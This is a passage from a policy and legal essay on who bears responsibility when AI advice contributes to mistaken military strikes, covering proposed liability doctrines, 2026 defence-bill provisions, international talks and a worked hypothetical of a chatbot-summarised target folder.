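Their second concept, the "digital co-perpetrator", attaches responsibility to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. It is meant to cover commanders who know about a risk but are not nearly certain that harm will result. "More likely" is hard to apply because it depends on the comparison used. A tool can err less often per target than analysts do and still cause more mistaken strikes in total. Courts could confine the concept to risks that the commander knew about and could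 not justify, but it would then be the same as recklessness. Bo's proposal to read intent more broadly would cover the same commanders without treating the software as a participant.

### Presuming that the commander was reckless

Another approach would keep the existing offence but change what the prosecutor has to prove. A law could list high-risk tools, such as those that propose targets or estimate civilian deaths. If a commander authorised one and it contributed to an unlawful strike, the court would presume that the commander was reckless. The commander could rebut the presumption by producing test results, conditions of use or evidence of an independent check.

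The presumption would remove the incentive under present law to avoid learning about a tool's errors, because the commander who had read the error reports and acted on them would be the one with evidence to show the court.

The presumption is also hard to reconcile with the right to a fair trial. Article 67 of the Rome Statute protects the accused from "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal", so the International Criminal Court could not adopt the presumption unless states amended the statute. American courts would probably resist it too. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the jury might have thought that the law presumed the defendant's intent.

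A legislature can avoid the problem by making it an offence for a commander to authorise a listed tool for targeting without seeing evidence of how often it is wrong. The offence would apply whether or not anyone died, and the prosecutor would have to prove each part of it. The sentence would be far lower than for a war crime, which seems right because the commander's fault was not looking at the evidence. This also fits Coco's suggestion of a lesser offence based on negligence.

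### Suppliers and engineers

The people who build a tool usually know more about its faults than the commander who uses it. *Contemporary accomplices* (2026), published on the Red Cross blog in October, examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be liable under the Rome Statute. The Statute applies only to natural persons, so the defendant would be an executive or an engineer, not the company.

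Aiding and abetting requires a purpose that a seller rarely has. Article 25(3)(d) covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. It could apply to an executive who learned that a customer was deliberately killing civilians and kept the targeting software running. It does not apply where the customer was honestly mistaken, as is usual when a commander acts on bad advice.

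Companies can fairly object that they often cannot see how a military customer uses a general model, and they can point to their terms of use. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) argues that such terms, more than stable legal rules, increasingly set the limits on AI-enabled force. Its example is OpenAI, which clarified after a public backlash that its systems should not directly facilitate lethal targeting. The article describes these limits as commitments that companies can revise, and the Pentagon's insistence on "any lawful use" suggests that a customer can pressure them to do so.

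A narrower duty to disclose only what the supplier knows would answer the companies' objection. The supplier would report the conditions in which it tested the model, the errors it found, and the tasks for which it has no evidence, and would pay if it hid a known fault that led to a death. Section 1637 of the Senate's draft defence bill, in the text on the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor, already contains a comparable mechanism. It would make suppliers certify that they do not train commercial products on government data without permission, or face fines or loss of the contract. Congress could add a paragraph requiring a similar certificate about known errors. The certificate would not cover a chatbot that an officer opens in a browser, because there is no contract to attach it to.

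### Paying without proof of fault

Some scholars would go further and impose strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, recklessness or carelessness. Scharf and Bazzy name several advocates but reject the idea for criminal cases. Under strict criminal liability, a court could convict a commander who had used a well-tested tool and checked its answer against a good second source. Careful officers might then refuse to use such tools, including those that spare civilians.

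Strict liability looks much better if it means that the state pays compensation, not that someone goes to prison. There is a precedent in space law, where a 1972 convention makes a state absolutely liable for damage on the ground caused by objects it launches into space. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars. The Soviet Union paid three million, and neither side had to establish what had gone wrong on board.

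A similar rule for war could require a state to pay compensation whenever its forces attack a civilian object that they took for a military one. It would apply even when the forces had been careful, a case in which the United States considers any payment voluntary. Under such a rule, the families at Kunduz would not have needed to show that Colonel Klein had been careless.

The rule should cover every misidentified target, whether or not software was involved, because the harm to the victims is the same. If it applied only when AI was used, families would have to prove that a staff had used it while the armed forces held all the evidence, and a headquarters would have a reason to leave chatbot use out of its records.

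Governments are unlikely to soon accept a duty to compensate victims of mistaken strikes, partly because an enemy could inflate its claims and partly because they dislike open-ended bills. The United States already makes voluntary payments, and after the attack on the Kunduz hospital it gave families about $6,000 for each person killed. But payments that small could let a state treat civilian deaths as a minor operating cost while no officer's career suffers. Compensation would still produce useful records, because a ministry has to document a mistake to pay for it, and those records are needed to learn whether AI tools make such mistakes more or less common.

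### Training, named officers, records and tests

Militaries can change their practices without states agreeing on when a commander is guilty. Training is the least disputed of these changes. Courts have almost no common practice to refer to when they ask what a reasonable commander would have done with a chatbot's advice, and a shared course could create one. If every battalion commander had learned to ask who tested the tool, what they tested it on, and how old its data were, an officer who asked nothing would clearly have departed from common practice.

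Just Security compared the bills now before the Senate and found that they hardly describe what effective training would contain or how it would deal with automation bias. The content matters because a shared standard can be a bad one, as it was for the Patriot crews in 2003, whose standard was to trust the system. If a course teaches staff that a tool's output counts as verification, the next defendant will have a good defence. One remedy is to plant wrong advice in exercises and count how often officers catch it, as the West Point researchers did. The results would show the service whether its training works and commanders how far they can rely on a subordinate's approval.

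Naming an accountable commander addresses the problem that everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The *HALO Act* (2026), a Senate bill by Adam Schiff of California, would designate a commander who answers under military and international law for each engagement "or class of engagements". Designation stops officers from arguing afterwards about who was in charge, but it does not change what a prosecutor must prove, so the designated officer could still plead an honest mistake.

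The more serious worry is that the named officer becomes a scapegoat. Bo argues that accountability should extend to the whole system of people and machines. At Minab, naming a single officer would have made that person answerable for a database entry that staff at several agencies had failed to correct. It would be fairer to have one person vouch for the data, another for the tool and a third for the strike, each with the power to refuse. The "class of engagements" wording is also risky, because a thousand targets on the first day of a war could count as one class.

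Records would help close almost every gap, since most of the disputes are about what someone saw and when. A useful record would include the user's question, the software's full answer, the model version, the date of the underlying data, any warning on the screen and who dismissed it. In the Minab case, such a record might have settled months ago whether officials bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

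Officers may write log entries with later reviewers in mind, and a log cannot show what they believed. It also helps only if somebody outside the command can read it. An opinion article in Responsible Statecraft calls for compulsory disclosure of the algorithms in post-strike reviews, and for independent investigators with binding rights of access, on the model of civil aviation. International aviation rules, however, make prevention the sole aim of an accident investigation and expressly exclude blame, so that pilots and engineers will talk. An armed force that copied these rules would learn more about why its staff believed a tool, but prosecutors might be able to use less of what it learned. That is probably worthwhile for honest mistakes, as long as a separate criminal inquiry can open when the evidence points to something worse.

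Testing a tool before use can show commanders how often it is wrong. The HALO Act would require tests in operational settings with a realistic civilian presence, no matter how the Pentagon bought the system, so it would also cover commercial products bought through faster routes. The *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, would ban lethal autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human judgment. It would allow a waiver only if, among other conditions, the weapon makes errors no more often than people doing similar work.

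Comparing a tool's accuracy with that of human analysts would also suit advisory tools, but hardly any armed force has an accuracy figure for its analysts. A staff could produce one by giving the analysts and the tool the same few hundred old files whose correct answers are now known. A rule based on this comparison would still need to limit how many targets the tool proposes.

A rule can let staff use an untested tool to suggest where to look or to raise a warning, but forbid them to treat its output as proof that a building is military. This would address the objection, which commanders may raise, that they cannot wait for a test programme during a war.

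Three House members from both parties proposed the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in July 2026. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the act would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for five years after it became law, except in missile defence. This proposal deals most directly with advice, but Minab shows its flaw. The out-of-date intelligence database was a non-AI source, and it would have confirmed that the school was a naval building. The rule should require a source that is recent and independent of the tool's own data, which matters more than whether a person or a program produced it.

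### What Congress has drafted

Six Senate bills in the first half of 2026 dealt with military AI, and Just Security's comparison gives their main contents.

| Bill | Sponsors | What bears on advice |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act | Coons and Reed | Sorts AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need |
| Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act | Schiff | Covers weapon systems whose AI recommends targets; names an accountable commander |
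| AI Guardrails Act | Slotkin | Little; bans three uses, none of them advisory targeting |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act | Gillibrand | Sends uncertain outputs to a person for further review; requires audit records |
| Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act | Kelly | Keeps records of targeting decisions |
| Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act | Kelly and Cotton | Studies whether AI erodes the skills of its users |

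The proposals differ more in scope than in aims. The HALO Act covers AI that can "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets or courses of action", but only within an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, so it might not cover a program on a headquarters computer that ranks houses as targets. Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) covers any AI capability that the Defense Department develops, acquires or operates, which would include the chatbots on GenAI.mil.

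Bills like these usually become law, if at all, as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate version, which the Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June, largely follows Coons and Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), according to Arms Control Today. Their bill would make it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping rigorous human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reported that the committee kept that emphasis and added a phrase from Kelly's bill.

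Section 1647 of the Senate version covers autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. The department must design and use them so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The section defines this as three abilities:

1. to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system";
2. to ensure compliance with American and international law;
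3. to understand the weapon system's operational context.

The first of these suits drones much better than software that only advises. With advisory software, a pilot or a missile crew applies the force, and a commander can stop it whether or not the advice made sense. The definition does not require that the commander be able to trace a recommendation to its source, or have time to, so a commander with 90 seconds per target could satisfy it.

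The section's other requirements are more useful for governing AI advice. The department would sort systems into two tiers of risk, each with a required level of human judgment. It would review a system's design, review the system again before fielding it, and update the legal review. It would also test systems in realistic conditions, keep a repository of failures, and train personnel to question and override AI outputs. The Senate version adopts Slotkin's three bans without her waiver. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the ban on lethal force, which prohibits it "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Directive 3000.09 has used the word "appropriate" for years, but this has done little to settle how much judgment is required.

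Section 1653 orders the defence secretary to issue regulations that keep the use of force under a clear, accountable human chain of command. No autonomous or AI-enabled weapon system may eliminate human responsibility for its use. This principle changes little, since software has never been able to take over a commander's duties. It also doesn't lower the state of mind that a crime requires. The section's value depends on how specific the regulations are. Under Article 92 of the military code, a prosecutor could enforce a requirement that officers record every AI contribution to a target folder, but not a general statement that humans remain responsible.

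The House version is looser but addresses the problem more directly. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about force. The new text would have to cover human responsibility, traceability, testing, training and how systems are categorised. This would end the directive's exclusion of most AI advice. But the directive would remain Pentagon policy, which a later secretary could rewrite more easily than a statute.

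Section 1524 depends on a system's intended use. An officer who lets a chatbot meant for correspondence influence a strike may therefore fall outside the rule designed for such cases. The simplest fix is to define the category by how a system is actually used. In the same bill-writing season, the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* listed a provision on updating policy for AI-enabled systems right after one on deploying AI models rapidly, so more officers will have chatbots that they could misuse in this way.

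The Senate committee also wants speed. Section 1641 would build a department-wide system for AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, and would include a searchable registry of approved agents. Section 1642 would set security standards for agents by December 2027, with monitoring for unusual behaviour. A registry would at least let a staff officer check in a minute whether software is approved, and would make it harder to claim ignorance. Each entry should also state what the approval covers.

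Just Security identifies several gaps in the Senate bills. None systematically requires a civilian harm assessment for an AI system or a review after a strike to which AI contributed. The bills focus on the final decision to use force and barely address the earlier stages, when software selects which buildings reach a commander's list. They also set no limit on the pace of targeting, although Airwars counted about 17,000 American and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days. Of the missing provisions, a pace limit would be the hardest to get the Pentagon to accept and the most likely to give an approving officer time to examine each target.

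It is still unknown which of these provisions will survive. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had only cleared committee in the Senate. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists documents from the House stage but no compromise text, and none appears to have been public by early December 2026. Negotiators from both chambers usually settle the differences in time for votes in December or January. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. Just Security thinks it highly likely that some will pass. If negotiators keep only one of these provisions, section 1524 would do the most to address advice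 from AI tools.

### Diplomacy and decision support

The longest-running talks, which states have held since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern autonomous weapons and barely address AI tools that advise commanders. The experts' working definition covers weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention, so it excludes software that gives a commander a list of targets. Responsible Statecraft criticizes the group for producing no binding instrument even on weapons after twelve years, and calls for a treaty that imposes liability for civilian harm caused by AI.

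Other forums do cover advice, but their texts are not binding. The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed since 2023, explicitly includes decision-support systems, and its measures include training personnel against automation bias. The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits began in The Hague in 2023. At the Seoul summit in 2024, about 60 states endorsed a blueprint under which responsibility can never be transferred to machines. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 states present signed that summit's declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

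Since December 2024, the UN General Assembly has addressed military uses of AI beyond weapons, so far by collecting states' views and arranging informal exchanges in Geneva. This process is slow and may produce no agreement, but the views states submit could help a court decide how a reasonable commander treats a machine's advice. For example, if 50 governments have said in writing that they train officers to resist automation bias, a prosecutor can ask why the accused's government did not do the same.

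### One strike under the main proposals

An intelligence major has two days to prepare a target folder on a warehouse where a militia used to store rockets. To save time, the major pastes forty pages of unclassified reports into a public chatbot, although a general order forbids using one for target work. One report says that the militia has left and displaced families have moved in. The chatbot's summary omits this. The colonel in command reads the summary without knowing where it came from and approves the strike, which kills 25 civilians.

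Under current American rules, the major has broken the order and is probably also guilty of dereliction, because anyone who read the reports would have learned about the families. The colonel has a good defence to any war crime charge, but a dereliction charge would depend on whether a prudent officer would have asked for the sources. The state has probably breached its duty to verify the target, because reading its own files was feasible. The proposals would change this as follows, assuming each became law alone.

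| Proposal | The major | The colonel | Anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital subordinate | Perhaps, as the person who controlled the chatbot and should have known it drops facts | Only if the colonel should have known that staff used it | The developer in theory, but without control over the strike |
| Digital co-perpetrator | Yes, if the major knew that it made such errors | No | No |
| Presumption of recklessness for authorising a tool | Only if it covers users as well | No, having approved the strike and not the tool | Nobody authorised the chatbot |
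| Supplier's duty to disclose faults | No change | No change | The company, if it hid a known fault |
| State liability without fault | No change | No change | The state pays, whoever made the mistake |
| Named accountable commander | No change | Answers for the strike, at least to superiors | No change |
| Compulsory record of sources | Guilty of a further offence for omitting the chatbot | Weaker defence if the source was blank | Whoever checks the folders |
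| Non-AI confirmation of AI-generated targets | No change | Probably no change | No change |

The presumption fails where it might be most needed, because an unapproved tool has no approver. It applies to a general who buys a poor targeting platform, but not to a major who uses an unapproved tool through a web browser. A testing requirement also covers only the tools a service knows about, and the major's breach was to bypass that requirement.

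Requiring a non-AI source to confirm AI-generated targets may not help either. The warehouse was arguably not an AI-generated target, because people nominated it and the chatbot only summarised what others had written about it. Even if a commander applied the rule, they could use old reports written by people to confirm that the militia stored rockets there.

The result changes more if the colonel had known about the chatbot. A prosecutor could then use the idea of a digital subordinate, or ordinary recklessness if the colonel had seen the chatbot leave things out before. But a colonel who knew, and asked a captain to read the original forty pages, would have found the families. The reading would have taken an afternoon of the two days the major had. A service could require this check now by ordering that someone read the source behind any summary, and sign to confirm it, before the summary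 goes into a target folder.
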